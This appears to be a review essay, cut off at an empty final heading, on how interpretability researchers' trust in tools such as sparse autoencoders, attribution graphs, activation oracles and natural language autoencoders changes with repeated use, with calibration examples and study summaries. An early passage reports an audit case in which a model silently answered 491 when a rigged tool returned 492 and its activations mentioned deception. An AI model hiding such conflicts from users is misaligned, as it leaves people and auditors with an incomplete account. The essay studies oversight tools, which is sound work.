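# How researchers' trust in interpretability tools changes with repeated use

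## Interpretability tools, and what it means to trust them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. As a network processes a text or an image, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, to which nobody assigned a meaning. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn activations, or the causes of an output, into pictures, labels, graphs or sentences. A person using such a tool draws a claim about the model from the result, called a "reading". Someone who uses the tool for months makes many readings and develops a sense of which ones to believe. With practice, that sense may become more accurate, or the person may only become more confident in it.

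*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic was preparing to release. The auditors had noticed that the model sometimes ignored what a software tool returned. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict.

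To find out why, the researchers used a tool that turns the activations at each point of a transcript into a short English text. The texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and later went back to that stored answer. They also mentioned deception, but only where the model wrote the number. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

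The researchers then spent more time on a second method, a diagram of the internal components that drove the answer. It supported the first claim by showing that a component for "ends in 91" was already active on the original problem and outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The diagram gave less support to the second claim, that the model planned no deception. That conclusion rests mostly on where certain words appeared and on the researchers' judgment of how much this means.

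### What the tools show and what they leave open

Saliency maps are among the older tools. A saliency map is a heat map over an image, brighter where a pixel had more influence on the output. Feature-importance scores do the same for other kinds of input, with one number for each word of a text or each column of a table. Both show the user which parts of the input had influence, but the user has to work out why. If the bright patch on a skin photograph covers both a mole and its surroundings, the user can't tell from the map which of them mattered.

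A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. For each feature, the user typically sees the passages of text that activate it most strongly, often with a short label. The label is a guess, by a person or a language model, about what the passages have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, warns that people tend to project their own concepts onto these lists of passages, while the network may be using unfamiliar ones.

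Attribution graphs show how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them by replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researcher labels the nodes, merges similar ones and follows the paths that seem to matter. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* describes this as largely manual work, in which people build their intuitions "one graph at a time". Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model grouped the nodes and, on a two-step task about capital cities, recovered the expected intermediate group in 97 of 100 prompts.

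It is harder to judge whether the stand-in works the way the original does. The largest stand-in that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original on half of a diverse set of prompts. For any single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the two could still produce the same output through different mechanisms. So they suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the rest changes as the graph predicts. It mostly does, with some deviations.

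In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to take in activations and answer questions about them in plain English, such as whether a passage is positive in tone or what secret word a model is hiding. The user picks the question and decides how far to believe the answer. The wording of the answer is little help, because the oracle was not trained to express doubt and often answers even when its confidence is low. Less obviously, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, a confound that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes. It may also have a blind spot for a particular concept, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines, and a user who sees no mention of the concept could easily conclude that it is absent.

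The tool in the arithmetic case was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two models. One turns an activation into text, the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The training objective does not require the text to be true, and the text does contain false statements. The researchers advise reading it for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring words, but readers have to judge how much recurrence is enough.

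### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Sharkey and colleagues treat every such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, for instance by using it to predict what the network will do when a component is switched off. They add that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that validation has suffered because it takes so much time and mental effort. Researchers can't check everything, so they choose what to check based on what they already trust.

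Trust here means a person's belief that a tool's readings are right. Reliance means acting on the tool's output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong. The accuracy of the readings is a separate matter. It depends on the user as well as the tool, since two people can draw different conclusions from the same graph.

People's reported trust and their behaviour do not always match. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when using this interface than when using an ordinary one, a medium-sized effect, but their reliance on the answers did not change significantly. A study of that size could miss a modest change in reliance, but the result is a good reason not to use a questionnaire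 as a substitute for recording what people do.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British lay people a series of AI predictions about skin lesions, each with a saliency map. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so most people seem to have given one overall impression three times. A more useful question for researchers is how likely one specific claim in their reading is to be true, because the answer can later be checked.

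### Calibration and discrimination

A person is well calibrated when stated confidence agrees with the share of judgments that prove right. Of all the readings to which a researcher gives 80%, about 80% should turn out to be correct. A simple summary is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = mean confidence − share correct

A researcher who is 90% confident on average but right 70% of the time has a gap of 20 percentage points. A negative gap means underconfidence.

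Because the gap is an average, two researchers can have the same gap even if one is better at telling which readings are wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben each make 100 readings and get 70 right. Anna gives every reading 70% confidence. Ben gives 90% to 60 of his readings, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. His mean confidence is also 70%, so both have a gap of zero. But Ben can use his confidence ratings to find mistakes, since 24 of his 30 errors are among the 40 readings he doubted. Anna can't, because she rated every reading the same.

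Unlike Anna, Ben has discrimination, the ability to tell right readings from wrong ones whatever the average level of confidence. One way to measure it is to draw one right and one wrong reading at random, many times, and count how often the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 0.5, which is chance, and Ben about 0.79. Scoring rules combine calibration and discrimination into one number, but discrimination is arguably more valuable for deciding what to check. A constant excess of 20 points is easy to subtract once measured, whereas no correction to Anna's numbers will show which of her readings are wrong.

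All of this requires ground truth, an answer known independently of the tool, which interpretability researchers often lack. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that researchers have no list of a language model's "true" features to compare with those an SAE finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point about a model's beliefs. Researchers can get round this by training a known behaviour or secret into a model and then testing whether a tool reveals it.

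### How trust can move over months

Suppose a researcher's readings are right 70% of the time, and that this does not change over half a year. Confidence could still take any of these courses (the figures are invented):

| Path | Mean confidence, month 1 | Mean confidence, month 6 | Gap at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards accuracy | 85% | 72% | +2 points |
| Upward without accuracy | 75% | 90% | +20 points |
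| Downward into disuse | 75% | 40% | −30 points |
| Flat | 80% | 80% | +10 points |

The second row shows trust drift, a change in trust that changes in the tool's accuracy or the user's skill do not explain. If the confidence also persists despite contrary evidence, it has become entrenched. If the share of correct readings had also risen from 75% to 90%, the same rise in confidence would be learning. A trust curve alone is therefore not enough to tell these paths apart. Doing so also requires the researcher's confidence in each reading before the answer is known, the answer itself, and a log of which readings the researcher checked and how often they did not open the tool. Changes to the tool and to the difficulty of the work must be recorded too, since either can affect accuracy.

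Existing studies rarely collect all of that. Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project with it. Average trust rose, though the students also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer working with it. Their trust may have risen because they learned how good the assistant was, or it may have risen regardless of the assistant's accuracy. The study did not compare trust with accuracy, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

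Ventura and colleagues had the right answers and expected calibration to improve over their 15 cases, but they found no evidence that it did. This is weak evidence against learning, because the session took only about half an hour and the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case gave no reliable estimates.

Research groups can also lose trust in a tool, as happened recently with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Enthusiasm for SAEs was high in 2023 and 2024. Then Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests, and a much simpler method, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations, did better. The team made SAE research a lower priority. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes researchers who "really wanted SAEs to win" and were at first misled by promising results. In one comparison, combining evidence across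 a whole text raised the share of datasets on which SAEs beat the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the baseline also combined evidence this way.

So far this change in trust looks like a move towards accuracy, because measurements drove it. It is less clear whether the field then went too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports hearing from colleagues that SAEs simply don't work, and calls this an overcorrection. Smith and colleagues themselves still found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in datasets. Nobody recorded individual researchers' confidence as it changed, so we can't calculate how far it was from accurate.

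### The missing study

Searches of arXiv and the wider web up to December 2026 turned up no published study that followed interpretability researchers over time and compared their confidence with their accuracy. Most of the existing evidence comes from one-off interviews. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) draws on interviews with 22 industry practitioners, and *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) on interviews with people in industry and academia who use explanation methods for language systems. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), eight computer scientists discussed rankings of language models. Nearly all were pragmatically sceptical, and personal experience and contacts shaped their views more than the rankings did.

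*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) addresses the question a little more directly. Of 15 researchers who thought aloud while using AI research assistants, 11 treated trust as something they had to re-establish by checking repeatedly. That is encouraging, but they were being observed, and there was no follow-up to see whether they kept checking.

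Longitudinal studies of trust are scarce well beyond interpretability research. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) called for them, and argued that experiments don't measure trust unless they also vary how trustworthy the system is. Existing longitudinal studies tend to be short. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used a decision aid on 7 days over two weeks.

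Evidence about how trust changes over months and years therefore has to come from radiologists, operators of automated systems, and professionals who work with AI advice. Like interpretability researchers, these experts see an output, cannot fully verify it at the time, and decide whether to act on it. But the analogy may fail, and relying on it could lead us to overestimate or underestimate researchers' trust.

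Interpretability researchers often build the tools they use and know their faults. They can also test a tool's reading by intervening on the model, which a radiologist cannot do with a patient. The commentary *Methodological disaster zone* says they do more "hand-wringing" about their methods than any other field in AI. These habits and advantages should make their trust better calibrated than most users'. But knowing a tool's faults may do less to prevent overtrust than one would hope. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time although they recognised its imperfections. In interpretability, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition, using saliency maps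 as one of their two cases, and five years later Sharkey and colleagues were still complaining about untested hypotheses.

Other differences suggest that interpretability researchers could be worse than radiologists at learning when to trust their tools. A biopsy can show a radiologist whether a reading was right, but researchers may never get a similar check on a claim about what a model believed. The tools also change quickly. Activation oracles appeared in December 2025 and NLAs in May 2026, so a researcher may switch tools before learning where the first one fails, and trust the new one because of experience with the old.

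## How trust is updated from one use to the next

A researcher who opens a new tool already has some trust in it, perhaps because an older tool worked well or because colleagues recommend it. Statisticians call this starting level the prior. The researcher then interprets the tool's output, finds out or guesses whether the interpretation was right, and adjusts their trust. Their updated trust affects whether they use the tool again and whether they check its output, and therefore what they can learn from the next use.

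### A model of the update

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned part of this cycle into a formula. They describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α is a running score for the tool's successes and β a running score for its failures. The mean of the curve predicts the trust that the person will report:

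trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds w_s to α, and a failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β are the prior. Someone who starts at Beta(2, 2) has a trust of 0.5, and a single failure with a weight of 1 lowers it to 0.4. Someone who starts at Beta(200, 200) also has a trust of 0.5, but the same failure lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, helped by an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. When the model was given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models were off by 0.10 and 0.14.

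Most participants started with a favourable view of the detector, and for most of them a failure changed trust more than a success did. Trust typically changed a lot in the early trials and then levelled off, but some people's ratings kept swinging, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout.

The levelling off follows from the formula, because each new outcome joins a growing total. If the tool succeeds with probability r and the user sees every outcome, trust settles at

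r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at r, the tool's accuracy. If failures weigh twice as much as successes, trust in a tool that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.67. Trust can therefore be stable but inaccurate, though in this example it is too low rather than too high.

The formula leaves out the researcher's decision about whether to use the tool, which can make an early misjudgment of the tool permanent. If trust starts at Beta(2, 2) and the tool fails the first three times, trust drops to 2/7, or 0.29. The researcher may then abandon the tool and never see it succeed. Too much trust should be easier to correct, provided the researcher recognises the tool's failures, because they keep using it and running into them.

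### When most outcomes are only felt

The model assumes that users learn the result right after each task. Interpretability researchers seldom do, and usually have only an impression of whether a reading makes sense. A hypothetical example shows how much their trust can depend on whether they count these impressions.

Suppose a tool's readings are right 60% of the time. A researcher starts at Beta(2, 2), uses the tool 40 times and gives every success and failure a weight of 1. They check five readings, picked at random, and judge the other 35 by feel:

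| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 2 |
| Checked readings | 3 | 2 |
| Unchecked readings, judged by feel | 32 | 3 |

If the researcher counts only the checked readings, α is 5 and β is 4, so trust is 5/9, or 0.56. If they also count the impressions, α is 37 and β is 7, so trust is 37/44, or 0.84. The first estimate is 4 percentage points below the tool's real accuracy, and the second is 24 percentage points above it.

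Counting the impressions also makes the researcher more certain. The standard deviation of the curve, a measure of its width, is 0.16 for Beta(5, 4) but only 0.05 for Beta(37, 7). One more checked failure would lower trust from 0.56 to 0.50 under Beta(5, 4), and from 0.84 to 0.82 under Beta(37, 7). The higher figure would fall below 0.60 only after 18 checked failures in a row.

More use does not solve the problem. If the researcher keeps checking one reading in eight, and the rest keep feeling right at the same rate, trust approaches

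c·r + (1 − c)·f

where c is the share of readings checked and f is the share of unchecked readings that feel right. In the example this comes to 0.875. Trust goes on rising, away from 0.60, which makes this a case of trust drift.

A more cautious researcher does better, but perhaps by less than one would hope. If each impression counts for a quarter of a checked result, trust is 0.73. If impressions count as much as checked results but failures count twice as much as successes, trust is 0.76.

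The example assumes that the researcher's feeling is a poor guide. About 21 of the 35 unchecked readings would be right, so at least 11 of the 32 that felt right would be wrong. Someone with a better feel for errors would have a smaller gap. Choosing the readings to check at random also matters, because a researcher who checks only suspicious ones will find more errors than usual and may conclude that the tool is worse than it is.

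There is some evidence that people base their trust on impressions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lu and Yin that people with little feedback on a model's performance often judge its reliability by how much they agree with it. An interpretability researcher would be doing the same if they trusted a tool because its output matched what they expected to find.

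### Experiments with and without feedback

Ahn and colleagues tested how seeing outcomes affects people's reliance on an AI model, in two online experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants estimated how likely it was that a speed-dating couple would want a second date. They then saw the prediction of a model with an accuracy of about 79% and could revise their estimate. Some also saw an explanation, a bar chart of the factors that mattered either for that prediction or for the model's predictions in general. Some learned the outcome after each couple. The researchers measured reliance as how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, from 0 (no change) to 1 (adopting the prediction).

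People who saw outcomes moved their answers further towards the AI's, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the explanations had no robust effect. The AI was better than the participants on average, so relying on it more made sense. But feedback also raised the share of answers that went beyond the AI's number from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%. Accuracy improved only a little, and not significantly in the second experiment.

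An exploratory analysis of successive rounds offers a partial explanation. People relied on the AI less in the next round if they had followed it and then learned that this had made their answer worse. The effect did not appear among people who saw no outcomes. One bad result was enough to change behaviour, although it is weak evidence against a model that is right about four times out of five.

Ventura and colleagues did not show their participants the correct diagnoses for the skin lesions, which may be the simplest reason why calibration did not improve. Participants first received one of five introductions to the AI system. One contained no examples, and three contained confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Each participant then rated one of five sets of cases,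 which differed in how well the AI performed.

The set of cases mattered more than the introduction, but how much more depends on the measure. The cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction accounted for a further 5.4%. For calibration, measured as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance, the cases accounted for an average of 30.6% of the variation and the introduction for 3.2%.

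Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in the AI's performance. However, the cases could greatly affect calibration even if participants noticed nothing. Someone who always answers 70% is well calibrated if the AI is right on 70% of the cases, but badly calibrated if it is right on half. Since the cases had only a small effect on the ratings, this probably explains much of the 30.6%.

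The prior also seems to have lasted. Participants' general inclination to trust AI, which the researchers recorded before introducing the system, helped predict their ratings during the task. Fifteen cases may be too few to overcome that inclination. Because the participants were members of the public, the study can't show whether a professional who sees thousands of cases would learn more.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used a longer series with many more errors. Its 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. For 30 of the questions, the answer was wrong and the explanation supported it. The published procedure has no step that showed participants the right answers, so they had to spot the errors themselves.

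Trust ratings were 0.37 points higher when the AI's current answer was right, but whether its previous answer had been right made almost no difference. Over the whole series, average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5, even though the AI was wrong three times out of four. Most participants reported the same general trust in AI after the study as before it.

Fan and colleagues report that runs of similar experiences had large effects on trust. Average trust on the next question was 4.1 after one "detected" wrong answer and close to 2 after ten in a row. After runs of good explanations, it rose from 4.2 to above 5.8. These differences may not show that trust changed with experience, because detection was defined by the participants' own ratings. The researchers counted an attempt to mislead as detected when the participant rated it from 1 to 3, and as undetected when the rating was 5 to 7. A sceptic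 who gives everything a low rating will therefore produce long runs of "detections", each followed by another low rating.

The runs of good explanations have the same problem. Only ten of the 40 explanations supported a right answer, and they came in random order, so ten in a row would almost never occur. The long runs must therefore consist largely of high ratings. Lasting differences between trusting and sceptical people could produce the whole pattern, even if nobody's trust changed during the study.

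### What ten days with a coding assistant changed

Programming resembles interpretability work more closely, because people use the same tool on a hard problem for days. It also gives them quicker feedback, since code often fails visibly. In the study by Shah and colleagues, students' average trust in Copilot rose, but some students' trust fell. After the introductory lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the ten-day project, 39% said it had risen and 37% said it had fallen. Of the students whose trust had risen during the lecture, 40% said after the project that it had fallen.

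Of the students whose trust rose during the project, 57% cited correct code as evidence, and of those whose trust fell, 54% cited incorrect code. They had all been adding the same feature to the same program, but their experiences may have differed because of the suggestions they happened to get, how they worded their requests or how well they could program.

Different aspects of trust also changed at different speeds. The students rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their feeling that they understood Copilot well enough to know what it would do next changed the most, rising from 2.59 to 3.58 during the 80-minute lecture, which included about ten minutes on how language models work. Overall trust rose from 2.96 to 3.08, and then to 3.15 after the project, changes too small to be statistically significant. At the start, 87% of the students had never used Copilot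 on a large code base. They felt able to predict the tool after very little experience, but the study did not test whether they could.

*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) did test this, by asking people to predict what a vision system that detects body parts and poses would detect in new images. Akula and colleagues call the score "reliance", although it measures how well a person can predict the system, not whether they act on its output. They measured it repeatedly in eight people. Predictions improved significantly only after two to three sessions for what the system detected directly from the image, and after four to five for what it inferred from neighbouring body parts. The sample is tiny and the system has little in common with Copilot, but the two studies suggest that people can feel they understand a system well before they can predict what it will do.

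Users can also get quick feedback on the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that it was secure. A program with a security hole may run well, so the programmer has no reason to count it as a failure.

### How fast trust moves, and in which direction

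The experiments suggest that trust changes quickly when people see outcomes. A single harmful prediction changed the next decision, and most people's trust in the drones settled within a session of about an hour. But when people had to judge by intuition, 30 wrong answers lowered average trust by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. A researcher's first weeks with a tool may therefore matter more than the months that follow, especially if those weeks include readings they can verify.

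Trust rose when the AI was better than its users, fell slightly when most of its answers were wrong, and moved in both directions among the programmers, so these results don't suggest that trust generally rises with use. The direction seems to depend on what people count as a success. If a tool's output nearly always looks sensible and researchers count that as a success, the Beta model predicts that trust will rise, quickly at first and then more slowly, whether or not the output is correct.

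This remains a prediction, because much of the evidence comes from simple advice such as an alert or a number. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), it is still unknown how people adjust to advice in repeated, natural conversation. Free text might improve calibration by revealing more about an adviser's competence, or worsen it through rhetoric and appeals to authority. The same uncertainty applies to text from activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

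### Why heavy users' trust does not show drift

None of these experiments covers months of use. Comparing people who have used a tool for different lengths of time is an imperfect substitute. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 242 software developers in August and September 2026. They built a usage index from questions about how long people had used AI tools and how often they used coding agents, and a trust index from four questions about attitudes. The correlation between the two was 0.58, so differences in use were associated with about a third of the variation in trust. Ververs and colleagues believe that developers typically learn to trust and rely on these tools as they gain experience.

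Using a tool may increase trust in it, but a survey would show much the same pattern if trust led to use, because people who trust a tool use it more and those who don't give up on it. Suppose 100 developers try an agent. Half have a trust of 0.8 and half a trust of 0.4, and these levels never change. Each month, the chance that a developer continues equals their trust. After three months, about 29 are still using the agent, with an average trust of 0.76, compared with 0.54 among those who stopped. A survey at that point would find a clear link between use and trust, although no one's trust had changed.

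The trust index also partly measures use. One of its four questions is whether people let AI tools do more of their work as they gain experience. Another is whether the tools make them more productive, which non-users can hardly confirm. Ververs and colleagues acknowledge that scores on these two questions rise with use almost by definition.

Different comparisons can even give opposite results. Shah and colleagues cite research in which early-career developers accepted more AI-suggested code than senior ones, and students in a more advanced course trusted AI assistants less than students in an earlier course. These studies compare people by their programming experience rather than their experience with the tool. They also compare different people, so they don't show how anyone's trust changed.

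The survey's one piece of evidence about change within a person is that 68% of coding-agent users agreed that they hand over more work as they gain experience. They were reporting from memory, however, and some may have been right to trust the agents more. Ververs and colleagues note that coding agents became considerably more reliable in November 2025.

Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, raises the possibility that participants came to over-rely on AI for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond what they could verify. But such a study can still mislead if people who stop using the tool also leave the study. For example, a laboratory that asked its most experienced users of sparse autoencoders how much they trust the method would mostly hear from those who had kept using it,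 because colleagues who had lost faith in it would already have moved to something else.

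## Why outputs that make sense are trusted before they are checked

In the example with 40 readings, trust rose too high because the researcher counted every reading that felt right as a success. The feeling that an output makes sense is some evidence that it is right. How much evidence depends on how often wrong readings make sense too:

share right among sensible readings = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·w)

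Suppose 60% of all readings are right (r = 0.60) and 95% of right readings look sensible (s = 0.95). If only 20% of wrong readings look sensible (w = 0.20), a sensible-looking reading has an 88% chance of being right. If 80% of wrong readings look sensible (w = 0.80), the chance is 64%, barely higher than the 60% before the researcher looked at the output.

Researchers can see how often outputs look sensible, but they can only learn w by checking sensible outputs and finding that some are wrong. They have little reason to check an output that fits their expectations. As a result, they tend to catch the wrong outputs that look odd and miss the ones that look sensible, which makes w seem lower than it is.

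### Faults that participants explained away

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists using interpretability tools would notice problems. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task using 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

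Eleven other data scientists each explored the data and the model with one of two tools. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can plot each curve to see that input's effect. Five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a model that people can't read directly. Each participant received a printed tutorial. The researchers scored generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing a problem.

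| Problem | What participants encountered | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate jobs | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | The same information about education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
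| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants did well when the question pointed to the problem, as with the outdated data. Across the four faults in the data, they noticed something odd 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

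The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plot of age against income. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran statistical tests on the data, found that the results agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the tests and SHAP used the same false ages, so comparing them could not have revealed the fault.

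Several participants also trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two participants reacted differently, and one of them realised they did not understand how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to review all their answers, and eventually stopped trusting the tool.

Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the normal plots. For the others, the researchers had rearranged the input names in some of the plots so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

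People who saw the scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the content. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, and were about as willing to deploy the model. Across the survey, roughly two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. One participant with scrambled SHAP plots listed a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white as signs of a high income, and concluded that this made "actual sense". The list fits common beliefs about income, which is probably why the participant didn't question it.

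Few participants understood the scores in the plots. When asked to describe the score axis, only 5.6% did so accurately for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half showed no understanding of the axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or for the correct answers.

People who felt they understood the plots were, however, better at reading information from them, such as which input ranked third, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have been judging how easily they could read the plots rather than whether they knew what the numbers meant. An interpretability researcher could similarly get faster at following the paths in an attribution graph and mistake that for getting better at judging whether the model uses them.

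Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also slightly less confident in the explanations, but the correlation was only −0.17, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years of experience looked at scrambled plots and saw no "red flags".

### Settling for a good-enough answer

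*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later experiment, tries to explain this behaviour with the theory of bounded rationality. According to this theory, people with limited time and attention satisfice, meaning they accept the first answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. A readable plot may offer such an answer almost immediately.

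The 119 participants had worked with machine learning for 40 months on average. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about a version of the same income data. A control group of 25 worked in an ordinary programming notebook, with hints about useful code. The others had GAM plots, SHAP plots or one of two interactive tools.

The control group answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% to 44% for the groups with interpretability tools. The control group also took about 20 minutes on average, while the other groups took three to five. The interactive tools took more effort to use than the static plots but did not improve accuracy.

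Each question had wrong answers of different kinds. Some looked right in the plot or matched common beliefs about income, while others had no such appeal. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the harm came from plausibility:

| Share of all answers | Control group | Groups with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 42% |
| Wrong but plausible | 35% | 43% |
| Wrong and not designed to be plausible | 6% | 15% |

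Plausible errors became more common, as the theory predicts, but other errors increased slightly more, so plausibility accounts for less than half of the difference. The tools may also have encouraged people to hurry, which would lead to mistakes of every kind.

People in the control group also wrote more code and read more documentation, so the experiment partly compares doing an analysis with reading a finished one. An interpretability researcher who builds a tool and runs follow-up experiments may be closer to the control group than to the people with ready-made plots, but this may not be true of a researcher who opens a colleague's dashboard.

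Kaur and colleagues also asked participants how many hours they had spent with interpretability tools, and theirs is one of the few studies to connect such experience with accuracy. People with more hours were less likely to choose the wrong answer that stood out in the plot. The effect was small, as experience explained about 9% of the variation, and experienced people were just as likely to settle for a good-enough answer overall. They may have learned to distrust the most obvious visual cue while still relying on other shortcuts. One participant, for instance, described guessing which inputs mattered from having seen similar datasets.

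More confident participants were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. Part of this probably reflects the difference between the groups, because the control group was both less confident and more accurate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that confidence makes an individual user less accurate.

### Explanations that persuade

Plots require interpretation, whereas language models can explain themselves in fluent prose. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who would struggle to verify the answer themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer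 was right or wrong.

One group saw only the AI's answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the AI generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of it. The other two groups saw explanations that a different language model wrote afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and gave arguments on both sides in the other.

| What accompanied the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
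|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the seven-point drop when explanations argued both sides.

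The participants' ratings of the explanations are more worrying. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though the arguments had the weakest connection to the AI's reasoning. The model that wrote them had not produced the answers and was arguing for a conclusion it had been given.

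When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgments, where guessing would give 50%. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right in 67%. Some participants may have rated a trace as helpful because they already believed the answer, so these figures don't prove that feeling they understood the trace led them to accept the answer. Still, finding a trace helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Researchers who read the output of an activation oracle or an NLA face a similar risk, because that output is also fluent text about a process they can't see.

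### Agreement, disagreement and prior experience

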